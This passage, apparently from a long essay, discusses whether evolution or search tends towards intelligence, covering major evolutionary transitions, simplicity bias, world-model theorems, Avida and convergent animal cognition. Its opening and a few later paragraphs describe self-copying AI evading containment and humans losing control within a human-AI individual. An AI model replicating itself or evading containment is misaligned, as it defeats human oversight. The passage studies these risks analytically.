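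The choice may be hard to reverse. Müller and colleagues argue that imperfect attempts to contain evolving AI would favour whatever evades them, just as antibiotics that kill most bacteria leave the resistant ones to multiply. They therefore want complete, centralised human control of AI reproduction. Boudry agrees that AI reproducing in the wild would be difficult to eliminate, but he expects a long contest with no final winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software.

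### What makes a transition major

A population can evolve for a billion years without undergoing a major evolutionary transition. The biologist John Maynard Smith and Szathmáry, who later co-wrote the warning about evolvable AI, introduced the idea in the 1990s. Antikythera lists their three marks:

- Things that could once reproduce independently join a larger whole and can now reproduce only as part of it.
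- The parts divide the work between them, which makes the whole more efficient.
- New ways of storing and transmitting information arise.

Their eight examples include the gathering of genes into chromosomes, the origin of complex cells, insect colonies in which most members do not breed, and human language. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) separates changes in how information passes between generations from changes that also create a new individual. A honeybee colony is an individual in this sense because it produces daughter colonies that resemble it. It is much harder to argue that language turned human societies into individuals.

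None of the AI systems in the table has the first mark. A company's model never reproduced independently, so it had no independence to lose, and its users can still have children without it. Open-weight models do reproduce, with human help, but after two are merged, both originals can still be copied. Self-copying agents might one day form groups that reproduce only as groups, but an agent that can start a copy by itself is not yet part of such a group.

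The second mark is easier to find, since people and language models already divide work between them, as do teams of agents. All of these systems arguably have the third, because a network's parameters hold a great deal of information in a form that computers can copy exactly.

Even if AI were confirmed as a major transition, it would not have been inevitable. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) reports that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry thought the transitions they listed could easily not have happened, and that there may be no more to come. It also mentions an alternative view, that each particular transition is contingent but open-ended evolution is bound to produce some.

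### Rainey's three routes to a new individual

Most accounts of major evolutionary transitions begin with separate living things. These may be relatives that stay together (a fraternal transition), as when single cells gave rise to multicellular bodies, or unrelated partners that combine (an egalitarian transition), as when two microbes formed the complex cell. People made AI, so it did not begin as a separate living thing. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, therefore asks whether a lineage could produce a component itself and then combine with it to form a new kind of individual.

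Most things that lineages produce do not become parts of a new reproducing unit. Duplicated genes remain in the same organism, and tools and languages change human life without forming such a unit. But some cancers of dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish spread from animal to animal and have evolved as lineages of their own, so a body can give rise to a new Darwinian population. These cancers still harm their hosts, but Rainey and his colleagues have found that mutant cells that exploit a simple group of microbes can, in the right conditions, start new groups.

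He describes three ways in which AI might become part of a new individual.

Rainey classes current language models as AI that persists without reproducing. Their makers retrain them and keep the improvements, which resembles the inheritance of acquired characteristics, but the models do not have offspring. They can still affect human evolution, for example by influencing who meets whom. In an extreme case, institutions might let people have children only if they used a particular AI system. This would tie human reproduction closely to the system, but the human and the AI would still not form a new evolutionary individual, because they would not reproduce as a unit.

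**AI lineages that associate with humans.** In this scenario, AI systems reproduce and vary on their own and then form partnerships with people. If each partner came to depend on the other to reproduce, the pair could become a new individual, much as the two microbes did. Their interests might also conflict, and the partnership would need a way to keep either from exploiting the other.

Suppose AI were inherited as part of human development, with every child receiving a system copied from those its parents used, including what those systems had learned. Families would then differ in their combinations of people and AI, children's combinations would resemble their parents', and some might leave more descendants than others. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for a transition from within a lineage. It requires a reliable rule for passing the AI on, but no change to human DNA.

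Rainey's 2023 article describes an experiment in which an outside rule of this kind worked. Researchers filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green fluorescent bacteria, a mixture that looks yellow. Every 48 hours they chose 30 wells and used two samples from each to start the next 60. When they chose at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over every well after 35 rounds, but when they chose the yellowest wells, both colours survived. The communities could not reproduce as communities, so the researchers reproduced them by transferring samples, which let selection act on the mixture. Rainey calls this kind of outside arrangement a scaffold. Laws or customs could provide one for families and their AI systems.

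The length of human generations is a serious difficulty for this proposal. At 25 years each, 35 generations take almost 900 years, while companies replace their models far more often than once a generation. If every child got the newest model from the same company, the AI component would not vary between families, so selection could not act on it. The proposal works better if families pass down their accumulated data and settings, which could survive a change of model.

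Businesses vary and compete, but they do not usually reproduce. Rainey suggests that they could if an AI system stored a firm's routines, knowledge and training methods, because people could then copy the system to a new place and recruit staff around it. Businesses could reproduce much faster than people do, and competition would favour the combinations of business and AI that produced the most successful copies.

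Rainey and Hochberg argue in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) that growing interdependence could eventually bring humans and AI under selection as a unit. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) lists early signs they see of this, including AI's influence on partner choice, careers and education, and people's growing reliance on it for memory and decisions. By the standard of Rainey's later article, these are signs that AI persists and alters selection on humans, but they do not show that a combination of human and AI is reproducing.

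If a new individual formed, people would not necessarily be in charge of it. The complex cell formed from two microbes. One gave rise to the nucleus, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position even though they created AI. Hochberg is less worried, and says that losing autonomy in earlier transitions led to more complex and stable forms of life.

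### Whether the transition has already happened

Müller and colleagues say that evolvable AI could mark a major transition. Agüera y Arcas says in the Antikythera book that AI is one, because it creates more powerful predictors through partnerships between people and machines. He also counts the rise of farming and cities and the Industrial Revolution as major transitions. He likens the Industrial Revolution to the arrival of mitochondria because it released so much energy.

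His best evidence is people's dependence on machines. He illustrates it with a hypothetical nuclear explosion in space whose electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics across the United States. Mass death would soon follow today, but the country would have coped in 1924, when only half its homes had electricity and its essential machinery was mostly mechanical.

But dependence alone does not make two individuals into one. People would also die without plants, yet people and wheat reproduce separately, and a family can switch from wheat to rice. Brooks likewise does not take the growth of AI systems and their organisation into teams as evidence of a major transition, because similar changes occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution. Agüera y Arcas has a stronger case if a new way of storing and transmitting information is enough for a major transition, as it may have been with language.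 The disagreement is then partly about which of the marks a transition must have.

The stricter claim depends on whether combinations of people and AI have offspring of their own. Researchers could test this by following families with inherited AI systems, or firms built around copied ones, for several generations. New combinations would have to resemble their parent combinations more than they resemble others, even after allowing for what the people would have inherited anyway, and the inherited differences would have to affect how many descendants a combination leaves. The people and the AI would also have to be no longer able to reproduce separately. People could become completely dependent on AI without meeting any of these conditions if they continued to have children without it and to swap one company's assistant for another's.

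Evidence that AI evolves on its own could come sooner. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking whether an agent can create new instances, pass on changes to its memory or code, generate further changes, face selection, and access outside resources such as cloud computers. They also want developers to keep records of descent. If these records showed that modified copies became common because they were better at getting copied, without anyone choosing them, AI would be evolving in an ecosystem. This still would not be a major transition unless agents that once copied themselves separately came to reproduce only as a group.

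## Why a search process might arrive at intelligence

People who hold the convergence claim often say that any sufficiently rich search would arrive at intelligence, but this is hard to assess until somebody defines "sufficiently rich". If it means "rich enough to find intelligence", the claim is true by definition and predicts nothing. If it only means that the search has many candidates and plenty of time, the claim is doubtful, since the soups of SUBLEQ programs went through billions of executions without producing even a replicator. A useful definition has to describe the search and its surroundings in terms that somebody could check before knowing what it found.

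### No search method is best at everything

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved the "no free lunch" theorems. The main result, as *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) summarises it, is that no search method does better than random search on average across all possible problems.

Suppose there are three boxes, each of which holds either a prize or nothing, and all eight arrangements are equally likely. Whichever box a searcher opens first, it holds a prize in four of the eight arrangements. In two more, the searcher finds the first prize in the second box opened, and in one more, in the third. The last arrangement has no prizes. No rule for choosing the next box can improve these numbers, because the contents of one box give no information about the others, but opening the same box twice can make them worse.

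No method of searching for intelligent things can beat random search in every possible world. If intelligence consists of prediction, it would also be useless in the average world. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example of the colour of the sky. If every sequence of colours were equally likely, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand blue days.

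Natural selection almost certainly exploits regularities in the problems it works on, according to *Computability and Complexity*. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the learning problems people care about also share a lot of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to it. If many independent searches arrive at the same result, the explanation must therefore include something their environments have in common.

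The shared structure might be simplicity. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) tests this by giving simple problems more weight, much as Legg and Hutter's formula does with environments. Some search methods then beat others, but the advantage is small for large problems, because many problems are simple to describe but hard to solve. For example, six digits are enough to describe the code that opens a lock, but finding it takes about half a million tries on average. If the lock clicked whenever a digit was right, sixty tries would always be enough. A search therefore needs an environment that is simple and also rewards partial success.

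### Why simple outcomes are common

Even before selection starts, some outcomes are far more likely than others. If a monkey types 1,000 characters at random on a keyboard with 50 keys, every possible text has the same chance of appearing, about one in 10^1699. But suppose a computer runs the typed text as a program. A 21-character program can print a 1,000-digit string of alternating zeros and ones, and the chance of typing those 21 characters is about one in 10^36, far higher than the chance of typing the string directly.

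Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, apply this idea to genes. A gene works somewhat like a program, because the cell follows it to make something. Many different genetic sequences usually give the same result. RNA molecules 30 letters long, for example, have about 10^18 possible sequences but only about three million possible folding patterns. When inputs greatly outnumber outputs and the rules connecting them are simple enough, the probability that a random input gives the output x has an upper limit:

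P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) − b)

K(x) is the length of the shortest description of x, as in Legg and Hutter's formula. The constants a and b depend on the system but not on x.

If a = 1 and b = 0, an output with a 10-bit description has a probability of at most 1 in 1,024, and one with a 30-bit description at most 1 in about 1.07 billion. The first limit is roughly a million times higher than the second. With a = 0.5, the limits would be 1 in 32 and 1 in 32,768.

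The formula gives only an upper bound, so a particular 10-bit output could be rarer than a particular 30-bit one. Johnston and colleagues cite a proof that an output produced by a random input is likely to lie close to the bound. Many simple outputs may still lie far below it.

The bound also applies to one exact output at a time. There can be about a thousand outputs with 10-bit descriptions and about a billion with 30-bit descriptions, so 30-bit outputs could be common as a group even though each is rare. This matters because the convergence claim concerns a broad class of intelligent things rather than a particular one.

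### Proteins, tiles and RNA

Johnston and colleagues looked for this bias in more than 34,000 protein complexes, groups of protein molecules that stick together. They measured a complex's complexity by the number of kinds of contact needed to hold it together. The common six-part complexes needed few kinds of contact and were much more symmetrical than the full range of possible ones.

Natural selection could have favored symmetrical proteins if they work better. Researchers therefore simulated the evolution of shapes built from square tiles that stick together, and gave every 16-tile shape the same fitness. About 30 percent of the runs ended with one of the 17 most symmetrical shapes, out of 13,079,255 possible 16-tile shapes. Selection explains why the shapes had 16 tiles but not why they were symmetrical, because an asymmetrical 16-tile shape would have been just as fit.

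RNA gave similar results. Of the roughly three million folding patterns available to 30-letter molecules, a database of natural RNA contained only 17,603, and these were much simpler than most. Pattern frequencies in the database matched those from random sequences fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. For 100-letter molecules, which the team sorted into broader classes of shape, the correlation was 0.92. Selection still matters for RNA, but it can only act on the variants that arise, and simple ones arise more often.

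The evidence is weaker for whole bodies. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* finds the same bias in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, computer drawings generated from a few simulated genes, but notes that clear evidence is harder to find in the development of real organisms. Johnston and colleagues also expect the bias to be weak for traits that depend on many genes, where variation may be more even. Animal intelligence is such a trait, although the bias may have mattered more over the long periods in which new kinds of nervous system arose.

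*Optima and Simplicity in Nature* (2022) offers a separate reason to expect simple results, arguing that the best solution to a problem is often simple when the constraints are simple. A soap bubble is round, without any genes to encode its shape, because a sphere encloses a given volume of air with the least surface. Independent searches could therefore find the same simple solution because it is easy to generate, because it is the best one, or both.

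### Whether simplicity favours intelligence

Because of this bias, no search will find a fully educated mind by sampling at random. A language model with billions of parameters has a very long description, and so does an adult's brain with everything the adult has learned. With a = 1 and b = 0, an output whose shortest description is only 1,000 bits long has at most a one in 10^301 chance of being sampled.

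To produce an intelligent system, a search may only need to find a learning rule that lets the system acquire the rest from experience. The rule for gradient descent fits on one line, but a short program that applies it to a large amount of text can produce a network with a very long description. Most of the extra information comes from the text. Someone who had the text, the network's design, the training program and the random numbers it used could reconstruct the network exactly.

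This makes intelligence easier to find, but it doesn't make learning the most likely outcome. A program that always gives the same answer is shorter than one that learns, so the simplicity bias favours it. For learning to emerge, something in the environment has to penalise the constant answer. Biological learning machinery may also not be very simple. Hannun distinguishes what an animal learns in its lifetime from the inherited machinery that lets it learn, which took evolution billions of years to build.

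A further difficulty is that a short rule may need a very long time to produce anything interesting. Computer scientists call this property logical depth, and Johnston and colleagues leave open how it changes the bias they describe. A mind that results from a short rule and years of experience is deep in roughly this sense. RNA's folding follows fairly quickly from its sequence, so the evidence from RNA may be a poor guide to such a mind.

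Simplicity bias could still help in two ways. Johnston and colleagues suggest that simple parts tolerate mutations better, which makes them easier to adapt and combine into complicated organisms. They also note that neural networks with random parameters tend to compute simple functions, and that training finds each function about as often as random parameters produce it. This bias may help networks find the regularities in their data instead of memorising the examples, but the networks' designers had already decided to build something that learns.

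### What a general agent has to know

Independent searches may also have something in common because some tasks are impossible without certain knowledge. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem of this kind. Here, an agent is anything that chooses actions in response to its situation and a goal, and a world model is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead to each possible next situation. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) warns that other researchers use "world model" for quite different things, including video generators and learned simulators.

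The theorem makes these assumptions about the environment:

- It has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two possible actions.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The probabilities that connect actions to their results never change.
- The agent can observe the whole state.

The agent must also be deterministic and good at a wide range of goals. Some of these goals consist of up to n subgoals in a fixed order, and others let the agent choose between such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action has a certain result, one can then calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most:

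|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, so the agent succeeds at least 90 percent as often as the best possible agent. If it can handle goals with 101 subgoals, the error is at most about 0.07. With 10,001 subgoals, the error is below 0.01, and even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate would have an error of no more than about 0.02. The limit is less informative for rare events. If P is 0.001, the limit for the 90-percent agent with 101 subgoals is about 0.005, five times P, so the agent may know almost nothing about such events.

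The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a push opens a sticking door 70 percent of the time. The agent succeeds if it presses a red button and the door then opens on at most k of 100 pushes, or if it presses a blue button and the door then opens on more than k. An ideal agent will press blue when k is 69 or less and red when k is 70 or more. An observer can infer the door's probability from where the agent switches, without looking inside the agent or asking what it believes.

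The "good regulator theorem" of 1970 supposedly proved that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that this "model" could be a rule that takes the same action in every state. Their theorem avoids this problem, since nobody could predict an environment from such a rule. They tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the average error was low and shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

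Real environments violate the assumptions too. Death is irreversible, so an animal can't get from every state to every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that observe only part of their surroundings and agents that choose partly at random. It also proves that competence at a smaller set of goals is enough for the result to hold. The theorem still requires a finite environment in which every state can be reached from every other.

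The theorem also doesn't establish that an agent uses its world model to plan, or that it stores the model in any recognisable form. It depends only on the agent's choices, so it would apply equally to an impossibly large lookup table that made the same choices. Two general agents in the same environment must contain much of the same information, but they could store and use it in entirely different ways.

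This supports one part of the convergence claim, that intelligent systems share features, but not the other, that searches find intelligent systems. Anything that flies by flapping must generate lift, but we can't infer from this alone whether flying animals are common. Likewise, the theorem describes what a general agent must know if one exists, not how likely evolution or engineering is to produce one.

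Richens and colleagues suggest how evolution might produce world models. An animal needs one if it must get unfamiliar tasks with several steps right the first time, perhaps because a mistake would kill it. They think this could explain many human-like abilities without appealing to a complicated social life or an unpredictable food supply. But they also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action doesn't need to learn a world model, even to act perfectly. A bacterium swimming towards sugar is closer to that agent than to a general one. The suggestion applies to lineages that face long, unfamiliar tasks and can support the machinery to solve them, and we can't tell from the theorem how many lineages do.

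### What a search has to reward

Some evidence about what searches find comes from Avida, a simulated world of self-copying programs. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to study how evolution produces complexity. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but do nothing else. The program had 50 instructions, each one of 26 possible kinds. Copying errors caused mutations, and programs competed for the energy they needed to run.

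Programs could earn extra energy by performing nine logic functions. The hardest, called EQU, compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. The only logical instruction available was NAND, which outputs a 0 if both inputs are 1 and a 1 otherwise. EQU requires at least five NANDs in the right arrangement, and the shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions. They doubled the reward for each additional NAND a function required, so the simplest functions multiplied a program's energy by 2 and EQU multiplied it by 32. They then changed which functions earned a reward.

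| Functions that earned extra energy | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The EQU-only populations failed even though they tested more programs, an average of about 21.5 million each, compared with 12.2 million in the populations with all nine rewards. Fifty failures don't prove that success was impossible, since a true success rate of up to about 6 percent could have produced them. But the simpler rewards had a very large effect. They marked partial progress toward EQU, as a lock's clicks would for someone guessing the six-digit code.

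EQU evolved in at least one population under each of the 36 sets of rewards that left out one or two simpler functions, so no single simpler function was necessary. The routes varied from 51 to 721 steps of genetic change. In one population, the step just before EQU was a harmful mutation that destroyed the ability to perform NAND and cut the program's fitness by more than half. Reversing that mutation in the first program that could perform EQU removed its ability to do so. The evolution of EQU was therefore fairly repeatable, although it happened by different paths and produced different programs.

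A critic could say that the researchers biased the experiment by rewarding steps that led towards EQU. Lenski and colleagues reply that evolutionary theory requires such rewards, since complex features evolve from simpler ones that were already useful. This is a good answer to someone who doubts that evolution can produce complex features, but it doesn't settle the convergence claim, because people chose the nine functions and made the reward rise with difficulty. The corresponding question for intelligence is whether natural environments also reward small improvements in prediction at every stage.

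This suggests a more useful definition of "sufficiently rich": the search's candidates can include things that learn, candidates that predict further ahead are more likely to survive, small improvements in prediction already help, and there is enough time and variation to find those improvements. One can check each condition without knowing whether the search produced intelligence. The convergence claim is then that searches meeting these conditions usually produce intelligence, which could turn out to be wrong.

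Rewards for partial success can also mislead. Zare (2026) discusses, in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's experiments with mazes in which heading straight for the exit leads to dead ends. A search that rewarded closeness to the exit did worse than one that ignored the exit and rewarded new behaviour. Zare concludes that AI researchers should give up fixed objectives and let intelligence evolve in a simulated ecology. The maze results show that some objectives mislead a search, but nobody has yet produced a generally intelligent machine the way Zare proposes.

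Competition offers another kind of criterion, because each competitor's improvement makes the task harder for the others. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, studied this with Core War, a game in which programs called warriors try to make each other crash. A language model wrote and modified the warriors. Warriors evolved against a single opponent could collectively beat or match 283 of 294 warriors written by people, but any one of them beat only about 28 percent. When each new warrior instead had to defeat all its predecessors, later warriors did better against opponents they had never met. Warriors from separate runs also behaved increasingly alike.

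This experiment comes closest of these to the convergence claim, because a changing environment pushed separate searches towards a similar, more general strategy. But the runs were not fully independent, because they all used language models trained on human writing. That shared training could explain why the warriors were similar from the start, but it less obviously explains why they became more similar over the rounds. Kumar and colleagues add that random mutations could in principle replace the language model, but that knowing which programs are likely to work is crucial when most changes break them.

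### Why artificial evolution stops producing novelty

Most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau in complexity, according to *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025), although one might expect steady progress if a rich search tends towards intelligence. Researchers call a system open-ended if it continues to produce novelty. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that they have not agreed on an exact definition, but describes life on Earth as effectively open-ended over geological time.

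Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) distinguishes three levels of novelty. Variation is change that an existing model of the system allows, such as a slightly longer beak. Innovation requires a new model, as the first wings arguably did. Transformation changes the terms in which people build their models, and the origin of life itself may be an example. In this scheme, an open-ended system must continually produce innovation and transformation, not just variation. Open-endedness is hard to measure because, as *TerraLingua* (2026) points out, most definitions require researchers to decide in advance what to look for, while an open-ended system produces things they didn't anticipate.

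The fitness function may be one reason a search stalls, since selection can't favour further improvement once a population has maximised a fixed score. *Genesis* (Sharma, 2026) therefore removed the score. Programs survived by meeting limits on energy and resources, which the system adjusted to keep most of the population alive. In 7 of 12 runs of 10,000 generations, evolution remained active, meaning that enough genetic changes persisted for a long time. But the complexity of what the programs produced levelled off in all seven.

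Genesis still had a criterion of sorts, because Sharma chose the limits and favoured programs that did well on energy, resources and stable interactions. It also penalised long genomes, and the penalty rose faster than their length. A genome four times as long had eight times the basic penalty, which may have discouraged complexity.

Sharma next tested whether organisms need to change their own surroundings, as beavers do when they build dams. In ten runs of 50,000 generations, programs could release a lasting chemical. In ten control runs, trying to release it used the same amount of energy but produced no chemical. Complexity was the same in both groups, and the programs' behaviour didn't respond to the chemical. Sharma now suspects that fixed physical laws limit what can evolve. In a planned experiment, 100 simulated worlds with different laws will reproduce according to how much complexity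 they sustain. Selection would again depend on a score chosen by a person, but the score would apply to whole worlds.

Another possible remedy is to protect new kinds of program from immediate competition with established ones. Sharma first tested this together with a more compact way of encoding the programs. The test produced more structural variety, but it consisted of only two short runs. *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (2026), a companion paper, reports later tests in which the added structure made behaviour more efficient. This is encouraging, but still far from evolution that continues indefinitely.

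*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) offers a more general explanation of plateaus. It argues that an environment must keep supplying useful information to be open-ended, even if it has unlimited rewards and infinitely many actions. A game could have infinitely many levels and an unlimited score, but if the same button wins every level, a player has nothing to learn after the first. Hannun similarly argues that AI systems that learn by playing against themselves usually settle into a fixed state if their data and the range of models they can form don't change. Even the arms race in Core War slows down, because each new warrior makes up a smaller share of the opposition.

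Simulations of human culture suggest that the change from stagnation to growth can be abrupt. In *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution* (2025), technology kept growing more complex with no apparent limit only past a critical threshold. This growth was rare, late and slow near the threshold, but common and accelerating well past it. It depended on disturbances that made new improvements possible and on enough resources to find and adopt them. If biological evolution has a similar threshold, small simulations could stagnate every time and still be a poor guide to evolution on a whole planet.

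The simulations are small. An Avida population had 3,600 members and ran for about 16,000 generations, which is tiny by the standards of bacteria. Hannun adds that starting a search with fewer assumptions wastes more computation on uninteresting behaviour, so researchers may have stopped too early. The plateaus therefore don't refute the convergence claim for searches as large as life on Earth, though they do count against the idea that variation, selection and time are enough by themselves.

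Gradient descent on a fixed loss function has taken language models much further than any simulated evolution from scratch has gone. But it trained them on text written by people, who were already intelligent, so language models are not a clear counterexample. Their success is strong evidence that a simple learning rule can extract a great deal of ability from such text, but much weaker evidence that a search would arrive at intelligence in a world without intelligent beings to learn from.

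## How often intelligence evolved in animals

Animal evolution is a larger test of the convergence claim than any simulation. Animals evolved over hundreds of millions of years, with no programmer to choose the rewards and no human writing to learn from. But biologists have drawn opposite conclusions from this history.

### Gould, Conway Morris and Powell

Gould based his thought experiment in *Wonderful Life* (1989) on the Burgess Shale, a Canadian rock formation with fossils of sea animals from about 508 million years ago. Many had body plans unlike anything alive today, and he saw no sign that the survivors were better designed than the animals that died out. One fossil, *Pikaia*, seemed to be an early relative of the vertebrates. If chance had wiped out its kind, Gould argued, there would be no fish, mammals or people. *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic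 trajectories* quotes his expectation that a replay would take a path "radically different from the road actually taken".

Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist who had studied the same fossils, came to believe the opposite. In *Evolution* (2010), he argues that life has few workable options and repeatedly evolves the same ones. Flight evolved at least twice, and perhaps four times, among theropods, the dinosaurs that include the ancestors of birds. Some single-celled plankton have a camera-like eye with a lens. Another single-celled organism, which lives in the guts of worms, has evolved to resemble a tapeworm, with segments and attachment structures. Conway Morris thinks something very like a human was "an evolutionary inevitability".

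His examples show that many features recur, but they don't give a rate. Calculating one would also require a list of the lineages that had the same opportunity but evolved differently.

In *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), the philosopher Russell Powell points out that related lineages may independently evolve similar traits because they inherited the same way of building a body. Gould could accept such cases, since a replay of evolution that changed the inheritance would also remove the repetition. Powell therefore gives more weight to similarities between distantly related lineages. He thinks basic minds are a repeatable outcome because vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses) evolved them separately. He is much less confident that humanlike technological culture would recur.

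### What ravens and octopuses can do

Ravens plan for the future and crows count and use tools, according to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025). To test planning, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath taught ravens in 2017 that dropping a certain stone down a tube made a box release food. They then took the box away. Later, in a different place, they let each bird choose one object from a tray that held the stone and several useless things, and they brought the box back 15 minutes afterwards. The ravens picked the stone far more often than chance would predict, even when they had to wait 17 hours for the box. Bonobos and orangutans had passed a similar test in 2006 by saving a tool overnight.

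Nobody can be sure that the ravens imagined the box's return. The stone had already earned them food, so they may have come to like it. Johan Lind showed in 2018 that a model learning only by association could reproduce results like these.

Octopuses have a very different nervous system, with most of their nerve cells in their arms. In 2016 Jonas Richter, Binyamin Hochner and Michael Kuba taught seven of them to open an L-shaped container of food. They then put the container behind a clear partition with a hole so tight that the octopus had to combine pulling with pushing or letting go to get it through. Once an animal had mastered this, the researchers turned the container a different way, replaced the clear partition with an opaque one, and then varied the container's position at random. The octopuses slowed down at each change but soon recovered, and all seven completed every stage. The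 test shows flexible problem-solving, but not whether an octopus can plan for something it can't yet see or feel.

Parrots are intelligent too. In 2013 a Goffin's cockatoo opened a box with five different interlocking devices, without training, to get a nut. However, crows and parrots are fairly close relatives, so they are weaker evidence of two separate origins of intelligence than crows and octopuses are.

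### How birds and mammals build similar circuits

If birds and mammals inherited the relevant brain circuits from a common ancestor, intelligence in crows and apes did not evolve entirely independently. Three studies from 2025 looked for evidence of this shared inheritance in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which in mammals includes the neocortex. Birds, reptiles and mammals all have a pallial circuit in which one group of neurons receives sensory signals, a second combines them, and a third sends the result to other parts of the brain.

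Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, studied how embryos build sensory circuits. They injected chick embryos on different days with a chemical that dividing cells absorb, which marked the neurons formed that day. In one of the chick's two main circuits, the neurons that receive sensory input formed first. In mice, other neurons form before the receiving neurons, and the last to form combine signals. The last neurons to form in the corresponding part of the chick's brain aren't part of the circuit. The bird and mammal circuits also grow from different regions of the embryo. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues concluded that birds and mammals evolved these circuits separately. Their mathematical model suggested that both ways of growing a circuit lead to similar activity.

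Geckos have one circuit that forms in the same order as in mammals and another that forms as it does in chicks. This leaves open the possibility that the common ancestor had rudiments of both, and that mammals and birds each elaborated a different one.

The conclusion also depends on the team's stated assumption that inherited circuits must develop in the same way. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* gives some reason to doubt it. Two regions of the bird pallium start in different places but come to have similar gene activity late in development, so a neuron's birthplace doesn't always determine what it becomes. Some bird neurons also resemble those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

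The studies agree more about inhibitory neurons, which suppress the activity of other neurons. Birds, reptiles and mammals share most types of inhibitory neuron, and *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* finds that the DNA sequences that control genes in these neurons are similar too. Most excitatory neurons, which activate other neurons, have diverged. Birds and mammals therefore seem to have evolved similar circuits partly from cell types they inherited from a common ancestor.

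None of this is direct evidence about intelligence. Chicks, geckos and mice are convenient laboratory animals, and the circuits process sight and other senses. A raven may need these circuits to plan, but they may not be what makes it cleverer than a chicken.

### What the common ancestor already had

In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, who worked on the circuit study, compares the result to the wings of birds and bats. The comparison is apt, but it also helps the sceptics, because although birds and bats evolved wings separately, both evolved them from forelegs inherited from the same ancestor.

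The astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver takes this objection furthest. In *Paleontological Tests* (2007), he argues that two lineages can be independent only after they separated, because before that they were one lineage accumulating the same genes. His dates, with life about 4 billion years old, give the following shares.

| Compared with humans | Time since the last common ancestor | Share of life's history spent apart |
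|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 85 million years | 2% |
| Crows and parrots | 310 million years | 8% |
| Octopuses | 600 million years | 15% |

Shared genetic instructions can last this long. In *Conservation of cis-regulatory codes over half a billion years of evolution*, Ogawa, Liu and colleagues compared the retinas of lampreys, fish, birds and mammals and found that all the main classes of retinal cell had kept recognisable codes for controlling their genes. Lineweaver thinks separate lineages often evolve similar traits because they are adjusting the same inherited genetic switches. Life on another planet would not have those switches, so he thinks we can't expect it to evolve the same traits.

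The percentages probably exaggerate the problem, because for most of those 4 billion years the shared ancestors were microbes. Whether the last common ancestor already had the traits intelligence requires matters more. The ancestor of dolphins and humans was a mammal with a small brain, so dolphins add little evidence. The ancestor of octopuses and humans was probably something like a worm, with a simple nervous system at most. Octopuses are therefore the best evidence that large, capable brains can evolve more than once, but only in animals that start with nerve cells.

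Conway Morris replies that nerve cells were likely to evolve as well, because their ingredients are widespread. Sponges have no nervous system, but they have many of the proteins that nerve cells use to receive signals. Bacteria have separately evolved a kind of channel that nerve cells use to send electrical pulses. The growing tips of bamboo can contain 80 times as much acetylcholine, a chemical messenger, as a rat's brain. These ingredients help explain how nerve cells originated, but plants have had such ingredients for a very long time without evolving a nervous system, so having them doesn't make a nervous system likely.

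### Brain size and isolated continents

Lineweaver mainly disputes the belief that animals generally become more intelligent over time. Frank Drake, who carried out the first radio search for alien civilisations, told him that the fossil record shows brains growing steadily. The usual measure of relative brain size is the encephalisation quotient (EQ), which divides an animal's brain weight by a power of its body weight, often 2/3, and is scaled so that the average living mammal scores 1. With a power of 2/3, an animal eight times as heavy as another needs a brain four times as heavy for the same score. Humans score about 8.

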